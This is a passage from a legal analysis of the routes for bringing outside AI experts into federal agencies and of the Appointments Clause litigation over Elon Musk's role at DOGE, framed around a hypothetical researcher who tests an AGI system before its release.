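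A loan can last two years, and the agency can extend it by up to two more. The lender and the agency negotiate who pays. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* guidance says that the side that benefits more should pay more of the cost, but an agency may agree to pay all or none of it. The person must have held a career position with the lender for at least 90 days.

The agency can give the borrowed person a temporary federal appointment or take the person on detail, which is a loan in the strict sense. Someone on detail remains the lender's employee for most purposes, but the U.S. Code treats that person as a federal employee under the main conflict-of-interest laws, including sections 203, 205, 207, 208 and 209. Section 209 does not prevent such details, because the Act itself allows the lender to keep paying the person's salary without any reimbursement from the agency.

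Borrowed staff have more freedom than appointed consultants. They can lead a project, assign work and set deadlines, although they cannot rate, reward or discipline federal employees. OPM's guidance does not apply the consultants' ban on final policy decisions to them. It also allows a person on detail to fill an established agency position, so what that person may decide is limited mainly by the powers of the position and by the Appointments Clause.

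Either side can end the loan at any time, and it ends automatically if the person leaves the lender. The Institute for Law & AI worries that lenders would refuse to release their experts in a crisis, when they would need those experts themselves. The lender's power to end the loan could also weaken the expert's independence, because the lender could recall an expert whose findings it dislikes.

Separate laws let companies lend some staff to federal agencies. The U.S. Code's *Assignment of employees from private sector organizations* provision, part of a scheme for exchanging information technology staff, allowed a company to keep paying an employee it lent to an agency. Another provision lets the Defense Department arrange similar assignments for three months to a year, with extensions of up to another year. Employees lent to the department count as federal employees under the conflict-of-interest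 laws. No assignment under the Defense Department provision may start after 31 December 2026 unless Congress extends the deadline.

### Fellowships and the money behind them

A donor can pay for an agency's outside expert through a nonprofit. A foundation gives the nonprofit a grant, the nonprofit uses it to employ the expert, and the agency borrows the expert under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which may cost the agency nothing. The foundation usually cannot give the money to the agency directly, because an agency needs permission from Congress to accept gifts.

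AI policy fellowships have made this kind of funding controversial. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was paying for Horizon fellows who worked on AI in Congress and at federal agencies. Critics pointed to the foundation's ties to leading AI labs.

The conflict-of-interest laws do not fully address that objection. Section 208 covers an employer's financial interests but not those of the employer's donors. If a donor owns shares in a lab, a fellow whose salary comes from that donor's grant could test the lab's model without breaking section 208, as long as neither the fellow nor the nonprofit has a stake in the outcome. An ethics official could still use separate rules on the appearance of bias to keep the fellow out of the matter.

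Horizon defends its work mainly by pointing to the shortage of experts. It argues that the government cannot keep up with AI security threats unless it recruits people who understand the technology. One of its examples is the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian federal networks and had lost about a third of its staff in a year when it was given new AI duties. In 2026 Horizon launched an AI Rapid Response Fellowship to move technical and policy specialists into federal offices quickly, and it also runs a fellowship for the Energy Department's AI science programme.

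A fellowship body can also argue that it does not control the fellow's work. OPM's guidance supports this for loans under the Act, because the agency's managers initiate the assignment and can end it. The argument is reasonable for daily supervision but weaker for selection, because the agency chooses from candidates the nonprofit has already picked, and a donor can influence what kind of expert is available by choosing which nonprofit to fund.

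### Temporary organisations and DOGE

Section 3161 of Title 5 lets the head of a temporary organisation hire staff outside the normal competitive process. Congress or the President must have created the organisation for a specific study or project lasting no more than three years. Appointments can last three years and may be extended by two. Other agencies may lend it employees without charge.

The section also creates an exception to the ban on voluntary services. A temporary organisation can accept unpaid advisers, experts and other helpers, and must supervise them as it would paid staff. Volunteers remain subject to the conflict-of-interest laws.

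President Trump used section 3161 for part of DOGE. His order of 20 January 2025 renamed the US Digital Service and set up a temporary organisation inside it, which was to pursue an 18-month agenda and close on 4 July 2026. The order also required agencies to form DOGE teams. As a result, many people associated with DOGE held agency jobs unrelated to section 3161.

The section governs hiring and gives a temporary organisation no power over other agencies. It also contains no rule like the one that keeps consultants from making final policy decisions. The decisions staff may make depend on the powers the organisation gets from other sources and on whether the Appointments Clause allows staff to use those powers.

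### Unpaid executives under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the President direct industry for national defence, contains two staffing powers. The first lets the government employ people "of outstanding experience and ability" without pay to help carry out the Act. These posts should be advisory where possible. Someone may fill a non-advisory post only if the job needs outstanding ability that the government cannot get from a full-time, salaried employee. Even then, on policy matters the person may only advise the full-time, salaried officials responsible for the decision.

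Congress originally exempted these unpaid executives from several conflict-of-interest laws. The 1962 overhaul that created SGE status ended such exemptions for executive branch staff, so the ordinary laws now apply to them. The agency head must also avoid, as far as possible, conflicts between the executives' public duties and private interests.

The second power allows for a reserve of executives from outside government who train to fill senior federal posts in a national defence emergency. A 2012 executive order lets an agency activate its reservists if the Secretary of Homeland Security finds in writing that there is such an emergency and that the agency needs them. Unlike the unpaid advisers, activated reservists can hold executive positions.

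A 2018 law extended both powers to 30 September 2025, and an agency could use them after that date only if Congress extended them again. An AGI project would also have to show that it was carrying out the Defense Production Act, which would be easier if the government was using the Act to fund or direct the labs.

### The routes compared

In the last column, a "yes" is always subject to the Appointments Clause.

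| Route | Who pays | Maximum length | Ethics rules | May the person make a final decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract under section 3109 | Government, usually up to the top of the ordinary pay scale | One year, or longer if intermittent | Contract and procurement rules; employee conflict laws do not apply in the same way | Not under an advisory contract, if the decision belongs to an agency official |
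| Defense Department's own contract power | Government | None in the statute | Same as above | Same as above |
| Expert or consultant appointment | Government, or the outside employer if the person waives federal pay | Two years full time; no limit if strictly intermittent | Federal employee rules, or the lighter SGE rules | Not on substantive policy |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act loan | Lender, agency or both | Two years plus two | Main federal conflict laws | Possibly, if the position carries that power |
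| Defense Department loan from a company | Company may keep paying | One year plus one; no new loans after 2026 | Main federal conflict laws | Depends on the position |
| Temporary organisation under section 3161 | Government, or nobody if the person volunteers | Three years plus two | Federal conflict laws, including for volunteers | Possibly, if the organisation has that power |
| Unpaid executive under the Defense Production Act | Outside employer may keep paying | None in the statute | Federal conflict laws, plus a duty on the agency head to avoid conflicts | Not on policy |
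| Executive reservist under the Defense Production Act | Government, once activated | Depends on the emergency | Federal employee rules | Yes, if the post carries that power |

An unpaid expert appointment is probably the easiest fit for the researcher's 100 days. She waives her federal pay, her lab keeps paying her and, with a section 208 waiver, she can direct the testing project the agency hired her for. She cannot approve the release or supervise the agency's staff. If the agency already employs people who do this testing, its lawyers may object to appointing her at all.

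The lab cannot lend her under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act. She could take a job at an eligible nonprofit and go on loan from there after 90 days, but she would still need a waiver to work on the release unless she gave up her shares and any right to return to the lab.

The President could instead set up the whole AGI project as a temporary organisation. The researcher could then serve for up to three years, paid or unpaid, and the ban on consultants making policy decisions would not apply to her. But her powers over the project might make her an officer. If the secretary wants her to be able to block a release on her own, the safest course is for Congress to create the office by statute and for her to be appointed by someone the Constitution authorises to appoint officers.

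## The case that an official's approval is enough

The secretary could avoid much of this difficulty by keeping the release decision and asking the researcher only for advice. The Justice Department defended DOGE on that basis, arguing that the Appointments Clause governs legal authority, not influence, so an adviser who holds no office cannot violate it, even if officials adopt everything the adviser suggests.

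### Authority and influence

The department made this argument in two lawsuits over Elon Musk's role, one by New Mexico and other states and one by four nonprofits, including the Sierra Club. Law&Crime quotes an early motion in which the department's lawyers argued that Musk had, by the states' own account, "massive (perhaps even decisive) influence" over DOGE's area of policy but lacked an office with formal power.

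The *Reply Memorandum in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) distinguishes formal power from influence. Formal power is the authority that a statute, regulation or other source of law gives to a position. Influence is the ability to get things done through people who have formal power. The memorandum relies on the wording of the test in *Lucia*, under which an officer exercises significant authority "pursuant to the laws of the United States". It argues that a court should therefore ask what the law allows the holder of a position to do, and ignore what a particular person manages to do without legal authority.

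The plaintiffs had repeatedly alleged that Musk had no lawful power over federal contracts, staff or spending. The department replied that this allegation defeated their claim, because a person with no legal authority cannot be an officer. It conceded that someone who uses government power without legal authority may face a challenge on other grounds, but it asked the judge to dismiss the plaintiffs' separate claims that Musk and DOGE had exceeded their legal powers.

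Under this argument, a superior's approval solves an appointment problem only for people whose positions carry no substantial powers of their own. The junior judges in *Lucia* and *Freytag* were officers even though their superiors had approved their decisions. The department can accept those rulings because the law gave both judges such powers.

### Presidential advisers

The department first relies on long practice. Its *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), filed in the nonprofits' case, points to the White House Chief of Staff and the White House Counsel, who can have enormous influence across the government though the Senate confirms neither. The department's lawyers went further in the states' case, writing that a chief of staff who passed off her own wishes as the President's might be acting improperly but would not become an officer by doing so. E&E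 News' *Trump admin urges court to drop DOGE lawsuit* describes another comparison, to the policy "czars" earlier presidents chose to handle priority subjects.

The lawyers also cited a 1993 ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, that the President may organise his advisers and consult them as he wishes. A President can order a cabinet secretary to do anything the secretary may lawfully do, and can have an adviser choose and deliver the order.

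They added that Musk's role was personal to him. He was a special government employee with limited time in government, and they saw no sign that anyone would succeed him as adviser. If the role ended with him, he did not hold a continuing position either.

The historical practice is good evidence that influence alone has never required Senate confirmation. It is weaker evidence about an adviser who gives orders directly to agency staff without the secretary's knowledge, because the usual defence of a chief of staff is that the President or a secretary still makes the decision.

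### Andrade v. Regnery

The department's strongest precedent is *Andrade v. Regnery*, a D.C. Circuit case about layoffs. Judge Abner Mikva (1987) rejected a claim by seven fired or demoted employees of the Justice Department's juvenile delinquency office. Robert Diegelman, the acting director of a sister agency, had done most of the planning for the layoffs, and Charles Lauer, the juvenile office's acting deputy head, had done some. The Senate had confirmed neither man, and the employees argued that both had used power unlawfully.

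The employees received formal notice of the layoffs on 26 February 1982. On 23 March an Assistant Attorney General properly appointed Lauer as deputy administrator, a post that did not need Senate confirmation. The office had no administrator, so Lauer was in charge when the layoffs took effect on 26 March.

Mikva held that the employees' legal injury was the loss of their jobs on 26 March, and by then a properly appointed official was responsible. He called it "an everyday occurrence" for staff to devise and even carry out policies for which appointed or elected officials take responsibility. This does not violate the Appointments Clause as long as the appointed official has "final authority over the implementation" of the action. Lauer was therefore the "legal architect" of the layoffs, even though Diegelman had done much more to design them.

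The opinion does not discuss whether Lauer, three days into the job, could realistically have cancelled layoffs that the government had already announced. The omission helps the Justice Department because it suggests that legal power to stop the layoffs was enough.

The states tried to limit *Andrade* to cases in which an official in the same department later approves an unauthorised act. The department correctly answered that the appeals court had not relied on later approval. Still, *Andrade* only partly resembles the DOGE dispute. Both planners were already government officials, and the employees mainly complained that the planners had served in an acting capacity for too long. Nobody claimed that a private citizen with outside business interests had taken control of an agency. The decision binds trial judges in Washington, but the main case over Musk's role at the US Agency for International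 Development (USAID), which distributed foreign aid, is in Maryland, under a different appeals court.

### Agents and private bodies

An Office of Legal Counsel opinion of 16 January 2025 also supports this case. The Biden administration's lawyers issued it four days before President Trump created DOGE, so they were not writing to defend Musk. They concluded that subordinate employees who "merely assist or act as the agents of superior officers" do not need to be appointed as officers, as long as no statute or regulation gives them responsibilities directly.

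Such agents can have considerable power over other people. In *Steele v. United States* (1925), the Supreme Court held that deputy US marshals were not officers, although they could use force. The office applies the same reasoning to rank-and-file federal investigators and to government lawyers who help their superiors conduct lawsuits. An 1871 Attorney General's opinion suggested as a reason that Congress may have thought the office really belonged to the superior whom the employee represented.

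The opinion gives two reasons why investigators and government lawyers are not officers. The law gives the powers to their superiors, and their own discretion is limited. The first reason easily applies to an adviser with no formal powers. The second is harder to apply if the adviser works without instructions and nobody checks the results.

The Constitution also lets private organisations help run federal programmes. In *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Supreme Court upheld a law under which boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices and a federal agency approved, rejected or changed them. The producers could take part because they worked under the agency. The Court took a similar approach in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). The Federal Communications Commission charges telecommunications companies to subsidise services for groups such as rural and low-income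 customers. A private nonprofit company estimates how much the programme will need, and its figures count as approved if the commission does nothing for 14 days. The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three, reasoning that the company advises and the commission keeps the power to decide.

These cases concern the transfer of government power to private bodies, not who counts as an officer. The Justice Department argued that the same principle applies to both questions, and that what matters is "who signed on the dotted line". If a company outside the government can propose figures that determine what an industry pays, it would be strange if an official's own staff could not draft a decision. But in both cases a statute or regulation set out what the private body could do and what the agency had to approve. Informal advisers often have no such written limits, so it is harder to tell whether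 they stayed within an advisory role.

### The Fourth Circuit's stay

The view had its clearest success in the Maryland case. Twenty-six current and former USAID employees and contractors sued over the agency's closure, and on 18 March 2025 the trial judge ordered Musk and DOGE to stop taking part in it. Ten days later the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Maryland, suspended that order while the government appealed. Judge A. Marvin Quattlebaum wrote for two of the three judges in *J. Does 1-26 v. Elon Musk* (2025).

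He found it likely that Musk had acted as an adviser carrying out the President's policy of shrinking the government. On the evidence so far, Musk's role appeared to meet neither part of the *Lucia* test. He gave little explanation beyond writing that Musk seemed to be implementing that policy rather than using the authority of an office.

Quattlebaum said the trial judge had found that USAID officials had probably made or ratified the decisions to cancel contracts, put staff on leave and cut jobs, so those decisions could not support the Appointments Clause claim. That left the closure of the headquarters and the removal of the website, for which the trial judge had found no specific evidence that an official had approved them.

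Quattlebaum wrote that nobody disputed Musk's involvement in both decisions. The question was whether he had directed them without approval or ratification by USAID officials. The plaintiffs relied on news reports and social media posts, which did not show that officials had played no part. Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was also USAID's acting head, and his deputy Peter Marocco had taken up their USAID roles before the website came down and another agency moved into the headquarters. Quattlebaum also criticised the trial judge for assuming that USAID's leaders were blindly following DOGE's instructions. In effect, he expected the plaintiffs to produce evidence that officials had not approved the decisions.

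The stay was only a prediction about how the appeal would end. Quattlebaum wrote that the plaintiffs might still find evidence of unconstitutional conduct. He did not explain how much an official must know about a decision for their approval to count. The court also did not decide whether the government could close USAID without Congress. The third judge, Roger Gregory, agreed to the stay only because the plaintiffs had sued the wrong defendants. He thought Musk had probably acted as an officer without a valid appointment.

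The Fourth Circuit paused the appeal in June 2025, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Does 1-26 v. Musk*, which follows the case to February 2026. That month, the trial judge refused to block sworn depositions of senior figures including Rubio and Musk. Trial judges have also rejected the government's view at an early stage. In March 2026, for example, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia let the nonprofits' Appointments Clause claim proceed in *State of New Mexico v. Musk*.

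### Approval after the fact

Ratification happens when an authorised official later approves something another person did without authority. Courts borrowed the idea from the ordinary law of agency. If a shop assistant orders goods without permission and the owner later approves the order, the owner must pay as if he had placed it himself.

Applying this rule to government avoids delay. If a court cancelled a decision because the wrong person had made it, the right official could often make the same decision again the next day. Ratification also makes a properly appointed official answerable for the result, which is much of what the Appointments Clause is for.

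An official's ratification is valid only if the official has the power to take the action when ratifying it. In *FEC v. NRA Political Victory Fund* (1994), the Federal Election Commission had asked the Supreme Court to hear a case, though it lacked the authority to make that request. The Solicitor General, who could have authorised the request, approved it only after the filing deadline, and the Court held that this was too late. Some appeals courts also require the official to know the relevant facts and make a considered judgment, though they usually presume the official did so unless someone produces evidence otherwise.

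In *Andrade*, Lauer signed a ratification the day before the layoffs. The trial judge accepted it as one of three reasons to rule for the government, but Mikva found no need to consider it. Ratification matters more in the USAID case, because the government can defend a decision by showing that Rubio or another authorised official later approved it, even if someone else made it.

### The voters' remedy

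The democratic argument for this view is that voters choose one person to run the executive branch, and that person chooses whom to listen to. If an adviser does harm, voters can punish the President or the President's party. Trump announced during the 2024 campaign that Musk would lead an efficiency commission, so voters had some warning. On this account, a court that restricts Musk's influence also restricts the President's ability to carry out a programme that people voted for.

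Electoral accountability is a good argument against letting judges choose a President's advisers. It is less convincing about the Appointments Clause, because the founders required Senate consent for officers even though the President would face elections. An election also combines hundreds of issues in one vote, and a President in a second term cannot run again. The argument works best when the public knows what the adviser did. If an official signs a decision without revealing that an adviser made it, voters may blame the official and never learn about the adviser.

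### The empty signature

The main objection is that an official might sign without exercising independent judgment, because the adviser has the President's support or because nobody else in the agency understands the subject. Gregory makes the related point in his concurring opinion that courts should look at what Musk did rather than at his title.

The Justice Department's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* replies that courts have no workable way to measure influence. If they tried, it argues, whether a chief of staff was an officer or only an adviser would depend on whether people in the administration followed her advice. An aide could become an officer while close to the President and stop being one after falling out of favour. Nobody could know in advance whether the Senate had to confirm either of them.

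Requiring more than an official's approval might also slow government badly. Staff write most of what senior officials sign, and a secretary cannot personally investigate every grant or regulation. If anyone harmed by a decision could demand proof that the secretary had thought it through independently, courts would have to question officials about their private deliberations. Officials might respond by avoiding expert advice, or by compiling long records to show they had considered each recommendation.

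This reply is persuasive against a general test of influence, but less so against a narrower question, such as whether the authorised official knew about a particular decision and approved it before it took effect. Emails, dates and testimony can often answer that. Quattlebaum himself treated approval as a question of evidence. Courts also look past formal labels in related areas. The Office of Legal Counsel notes in its 2025 opinion that the Supreme Court considered "the practical reality of federal control and supervision" when it decided whether Amtrak, the passenger railway, was part of the government. Deciding who controls a railway is easier than deciding how much one person persuaded another, but the case shows that judges can examine practical control.

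### The researcher and the secretary

If the law gives the secretary the power to release the AI system, the Justice Department considers the decision the secretary's, even if the researcher designed every test and wrote the entire recommendation and the secretary read only the summary. In the department's view, this satisfies the Appointments Clause because the Senate-confirmed secretary had final authority and used it.

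*Andrade* and the 2025 opinion support this conclusion better than the precedent of presidential advisers does. The researcher works inside an agency and reports to a secretary, so she is more like the staff who planned the layoffs than like a White House aide. The argument that Musk's role was personal would not help her much, because her post would probably continue after she left.

Her tests may also not be an exercise of significant authority. According to the Office of Legal Counsel, the Supreme Court decided in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that the Federal Election Commission did not need officers to investigate and gather information, but did need them to make rules and enforce the law. Testing a system and reporting the results is closer to gathering information, so it is less likely to require an officer.

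Small changes to her job could alter the answer, even for someone who accepts the department's view. If a regulation barred release unless the head of testing signed a certificate, she would have legal power to block the secretary, and she would probably need a valid appointment as an officer if her post was continuing. If the regulation only required the secretary to "consider" her report, she would still be an adviser. An agency could choose the second wording and still follow her recommendation every time.

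If the researcher released the system without permission and the secretary approved a week later, a court might accept the approval as ratification, provided that the secretary had the power to authorise the release and understood what had happened. But if people outside the government had already copied the system, the secretary could not undo the release by refusing to ratify it. By contrast, an official who disagrees with the cancellation of a contract can often reinstate the contract.

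Under the department's argument, the secretary would have legally made the decision even without understanding the tests, having another expert who could check them, or having any practical ability to refuse.

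## The case that whoever really decides must be properly appointed

Critics of the Justice Department's position focus on who actually decides whether the system is released. They argue that the Appointments Clause applies to anyone who uses an officer's power in practice, whether or not a law gives that person the power. Otherwise, they say, a President could avoid Senate confirmation by giving great power to someone who holds no office.

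Two federal trial judges, Theodore Chuang in Maryland and Tanya Chutkan in Washington, have accepted versions of this argument in the lawsuits over Elon Musk. Chuang first ruled on early evidence, while Chutkan has ruled only on the plaintiffs' allegations, which she had to assume were true.

### The end-run argument

White House advisers traditionally tell agency heads what the President wants. In his 18 March 2025 opinion in *J. Does 1-26 v. Musk* (available on FindLaw), Chuang considered advisers who go further and exercise significant authority across the government themselves. He wrote that if courts rejected every challenge because such advisers had no formal power, this would "open the door to an end-run around the Appointments Clause".

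Chutkan used more extreme examples. She wrote that, on the Justice Department's reading, a President could authorise a "Prime Minister" to veto or amend laws, or let a foreign leader direct American troops, without violating the Clause.

These examples are less helpful than they look because both arrangements would be illegal for other reasons. The functional view matters more when the action is lawful. For example, an agency head can lawfully cancel a contract or close an office. If an adviser does it instead, the only legal problem may be that the adviser made the decision.

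A claim that someone acted without any legal authority is also hard to win. Under the test Chutkan applied in 2026, the plaintiffs must show an extreme legal error, they must have no other way to get a court to review it, and no statute may bar the claim. Still, she let that claim go ahead in both of her cases, so the courts would have had some power over DOGE even without the Appointments Clause.

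### Chuang and the USAID headquarters

Chuang's March 2025 ruling was the first to find that Musk had probably violated the Appointments Clause, according to State Democracy Defenders Fund's *Federal Court Finds Dismantling of USAID Unlawful* (2025), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers. The ruling was a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that depends on which side is likely to win.

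He agreed with the government that a properly appointed officer can generally fix the problem by approving what someone else started. He asked the government for signed orders authorising a list of decisions at USAID. It produced orders for most of those decisions, and he accepted that officials had probably made or approved the contract and staffing decisions.

The government had no such order for permanently closing the headquarters or taking down the website. For the headquarters, it offered only a record that GSA, which manages federal buildings, had cancelled USAID's use of the space on 7 February. Chuang reasoned that someone must already have decided that USAID would leave. The evidence connected only Musk and his DOGE team to that decision.

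At the hearing, the government's lawyer acknowledged that shutting down an agency would use significant authority. Chuang thought the same of permanently closing its headquarters as part of a shutdown, and compared that closure to the Defense Department giving up the Pentagon. No law required the closure, so whoever ordered it had wide discretion. The closure was also final, because the building went to the border agency. He found a likely violation only in this decision and did not decide whether the others were important enough to require an officer.

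The Fourth Circuit suspended the injunction ten days later. Quattlebaum, who wrote for the majority, agreed with Chuang that an authorised official's approval would have defeated the claim. But when the government could not produce a record of such approval, Chuang inferred that Musk had made the decision, while Quattlebaum wanted evidence that the officials had played no part.

On 13 August 2025, Chuang dismissed the claims against the President but let the rest of the case proceed. At this stage, a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation. According to *J. Doe 4 v. Musk*, a case summary by the Constitutional Accountability Center, Chuang rejected the government's reading of the Clause largely for reasons in the Center's own brief. The Center is a progressive think tank and law firm that supported the plaintiffs, so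 its account is not neutral. In January 2026, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Chuang also refused to let the government appeal the issue early, because he did not think an early appeal would bring the case much closer to an end.

### Chutkan's two opinions

Fourteen states brought the first of Chutkan's cases. On 27 May 2025 her court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, dismissed President Trump as a defendant but let the claims against Musk and DOGE continue. The states dropped the case on 15 December 2025, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's litigation log, *DOGE Musk Appointment/authority*.

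On 23 March 2026, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia refused to dismiss the nonprofits' Appointments Clause claim, for much the same reasons. Musk had left the government by then, but Chutkan held that the claim could continue against whoever now led DOGE. She added that a court could cancel policies Musk had started if they were still causing harm. In both opinions she assumed the allegations were true, so neither establishes what Musk did.

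The department argued that special government employees cannot be officers because their status is too temporary. Chutkan pointed out that the statutory definition includes the words "officer or employee." She reasoned that Congress generally uses "officer" in its constitutional sense and could have left the word out. She also noted that the Defense Department had designated civilian judges on a military review court as special government employees, even though the President had nominated them and the Senate had confirmed them.

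This is the strongest part of her reasoning. The department cited no authority for the opposite view, and a court can learn very little from the label about the job a person actually does.

A temporary post can be an office. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Supreme Court held that an independent counsel, a prosecutor whose post ended once the investigation and any prosecutions were finished, was an inferior officer. Congress also classes independent counsels as special government employees, so the same person can be both a special government employee and an officer.

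Chutkan used *United States v. Donziger* (2022) to assess whether the post was a continuing one. The Office of Legal Counsel later adopted three guideposts from that appeals court decision. In *Donziger*, a judge had appointed private lawyers to prosecute a single contempt case, and the appeals court found that they held continuing positions.

Chutkan thought the role of leading DOGE, as the plaintiffs described it, was not fleeting, personal to Musk or incidental to the work of government. DOGE's temporary organisation was due to last almost 18 months, and the wider body had no end date. The President could choose another leader when Musk left. The states alleged that Musk's work affected at least 17 agencies and the jobs of millions of people.

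Under *Tucker v. Commissioner* (D.C. Circuit, 2012), courts decide whether a person has enough authority to be an officer by weighing the significance of the matters the person resolves, the person's discretion in resolving them, and how final the decisions are. A person whose work matters to the public is not always an officer under this test. The court held that the tax officials in *Tucker*, who heard appeals about the collection of unpaid tax, were employees rather than officers.

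According to the states, Musk decided whether agencies would survive, briefed the President only "as needed" and often acted without consulting the White House first. Chutkan found that this was significant authority with very little supervision. She gave less weight to whether decisions were final, because the judges in *Lucia* were officers even though the SEC could review their decisions.

**Is an appointed official's approval enough?** The department relied on *Andrade*, in which unappointed staff planned and largely carried out layoffs, but a properly appointed official had final authority over them. Chutkan noted that the appeals court had a full factual record in that case, while she had only allegations. She also thought the department had misread the decision. *Andrade* allows staff to carry out the policies of appointed officials, but it did not decide whether someone without an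 appointment may give those officials orders.

The states alleged that DOGE worked this way. They said Musk threatened to call federal marshals when USAID staff blocked access to secure areas, and that the acting Treasury secretary was put on leave after refusing to stop payments.

Chutkan concluded that the plaintiffs had described a principal officer, who needs Senate confirmation, because Musk allegedly answered only to the President. Under Trump's order, the head of the temporary organisation reports to the White House Chief of Staff, but this would not help the government much, because an inferior officer needs a supervisor whom the Senate has confirmed, and the Senate does not confirm chiefs of staff.

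As of March 2026, no appeals court had issued a final ruling on the merits in any of these cases. The Fourth Circuit's review of Chuang's injunction was still on hold, and the D.C. Circuit had intervened in the states' case only on the timing of evidence-gathering.

### Can there be an office that Congress never created?

The hardest textual problem for the functional view is that the Clause refers to offices that "shall be established by Law", a phrase repeated in the *Lucia* test. Congress never created the office of DOGE leader, so the department argues that there was no office for Musk to hold.

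Wydra, Gorod and Becker-Cohen (2025), in *Brief of Constitutional Accountability Center as Amicus Curiae*, filed in Chuang's case, reply that the department has this backwards. They read the phrase as requiring Congress to create an office, which must then be filled in the way the Constitution requires. They argue that a President who creates a powerful office alone violates the first requirement and cannot use that violation to avoid the second.

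They have strong historical evidence. British kings could both create offices and fill them, and by the time George III came to the throne, almost 200 members of the House of Commons held posts under the Crown. The Declaration of Independence complains that he had set up "a multitude of New Offices". The American founders separated the two powers. In 1789 George Washington was already consulting Alexander Hamilton regularly, but he waited until Congress had created the post of Treasury Secretary before nominating him to it nine days later.

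Wydra and colleagues also rely on *United States v. Maurice* (1823), which they describe as the first judicial interpretation of the Clause. The Secretary of War had appointed James Maurice to buy supplies and pay workers for the army. Chief Justice John Marshall, sitting in a lower court, rejected the view that the appointment rules covered only offices created by law, because it would let the executive invent offices wherever Congress had been silent and then fill them. The ruling does not bind today's courts, but it bears directly on the department's argument.

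Unexpected support also came from Justice Clarence Thomas, who wrote in 2024, in a case about Trump's own prosecution, that the executive cannot create and fill an office unless Congress has agreed that it should exist. Chutkan quoted him in both opinions.

The more recent case law supports the plaintiffs less than their side suggests. In 2000 the D.C. Circuit called the "established by Law" question a "threshold trigger" for the Clause, which sounds like the department's view. Chuang, Chutkan and the Center all answer with *Tucker*, in which the same court said it would be "anomalous" to exempt a position merely because nobody had formally created it. But the court was describing positions "to which Congress assigned 'significant authority'". The Center's brief omits those words from its quotation. Chutkan included them in 2026 but did not explain how they fit a case in which the plaintiffs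 themselves insist that Congress assigned Musk nothing.

The meaning of "law" is also disputed in the second half of the test. An officer must exercise authority "pursuant to the laws of the United States", and the department asks how someone with no lawful power could do that. Wydra and colleagues answer with the Office of Legal Counsel's 2007 memorandum, under which courts should look at the functions that legal authority gives a position and ignore the form it uses to do so. This helps the plaintiffs if an executive order counts as legal authority, but it does not obviously help them if Musk took power that no order had given him.

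Trump's orders did give DOGE some formal powers. A February 2025 order bars an agency from filling a vacancy that its DOGE team leader thinks should stay empty, unless the agency head decides otherwise. A claim based on such powers would be easier to reconcile with the Appointments Clause than one based on Musk's influence alone, but it would be much narrower because the agency head can overrule the team leader.

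On balance, the Center has the better reading of the Clause's purpose, and *Maurice* supports it. The Supreme Court is less certain to agree, because it has always applied its modern test to positions created by statute, and nobody in *Lucia* disputed that point.

### Whose job was it?

The White House maintained that Musk was a senior adviser to the President and had never been DOGE's administrator. On 19 February 2025, however, Trump told an audience of investors that he had created DOGE and "put a man named Elon Musk in charge". Six days later the White House named Amy Gleason as acting administrator. Chuang was unconvinced by the White House's account, partly because the government's lawyer could not tell him who had held the post before Gleason.

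Chuang therefore treated Musk as the person probably doing the administrator's job. The executive orders on DOGE do not name Musk or anyone else, and the White House had at times described other people as DOGE's leaders. Chuang contrasted the continuous work of DOGE's leader with that of the surgeon in *United States v. Germaine* (1878), who examined pension applicants only when the government called on him and was not an officer.

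Chutkan made a different argument in 2026. She reasoned that Musk had to leave after 130 days, so an organisation planned for about 18 months would need another leader. But the limit does not force anyone to leave and allows up to 130 days of work every year, so Musk could have led DOGE part-time for the whole period. Her points that the President could replace him and that DOGE would carry on were stronger.

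A deeper problem for the functional view is that its supporters measure authority by what Musk could do in practice, but continuity by the job that somebody else could inherit. If his power came from the President's personal confidence, Gleason may have inherited the title without the power. The department could then argue that the influential role ended with Musk and that the continuing role was never very powerful.

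The plaintiffs' best answer is that every senior post depends partly on the President's confidence. A Treasury Secretary who loses that confidence has less real power than their predecessor, but the office continues. This answer works well for a post with defined duties. For DOGE's leader, the plaintiffs would have to show that the power to direct agencies came with the job, for example by proving that later leaders also gave orders that agencies followed.

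### Orders and strong advice

If real power makes someone an officer, courts need a way to tell an adviser who gives orders from one who is only very persuasive. The department's lawyers think courts cannot do this consistently. A commentary in the Yale Journal on Regulation calls Musk a "functionary" who assisted the President, and compares him to the sorcerer's apprentice.

The allegations in Chutkan's cases suggest that an adviser is probably giving orders if staff carry out the adviser's requests before any official approves them, or if officials who object lose their posts. The states allege in their complaint that Labor Department managers told employees to do whatever Musk's team asked and not to ask questions. By contrast, an official who receives a proposal, changes part of it and rejects the rest is plainly taking advice.

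These signs work less well when the President is involved. A chief of staff can also tell a cabinet secretary to do something, and the secretary may be fired for refusing. Nobody thinks this makes the chief of staff an officer, because the order comes from the President. Musk said publicly that he had checked with Trump several times about shutting down USAID and that Trump had agreed. Chuang noted the remark, but he looked for evidence that a USAID official had given approval and did not discuss whether the President's agreement would be enough.

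Chutkan answered that the plaintiffs had described someone who made decisions himself rather than only passing on the President's. They also alleged that the President was largely a "rubber stamp". To prove this, they might have to show that the President agreed to things without really considering them, and judges have good reasons to avoid that inquiry. A President is entitled to trust an adviser's judgment, even on matters he has not studied.

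A narrower version of the functional view avoids most of these problems. A court would ask whether anyone with legal power over a particular decision made or approved it before it took effect, and whether that person was free to refuse. Chuang asked roughly the first question about the USAID headquarters, and Chutkan's discussion of threats bears on the second. Judges could answer both from documents and testimony without measuring anyone's influence.

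The narrower version covers officials whom an adviser ignored or threatened. Its drawback for supporters is that it does not cover an official who freely approves a recommendation without understanding it.

### The researcher and the three factors

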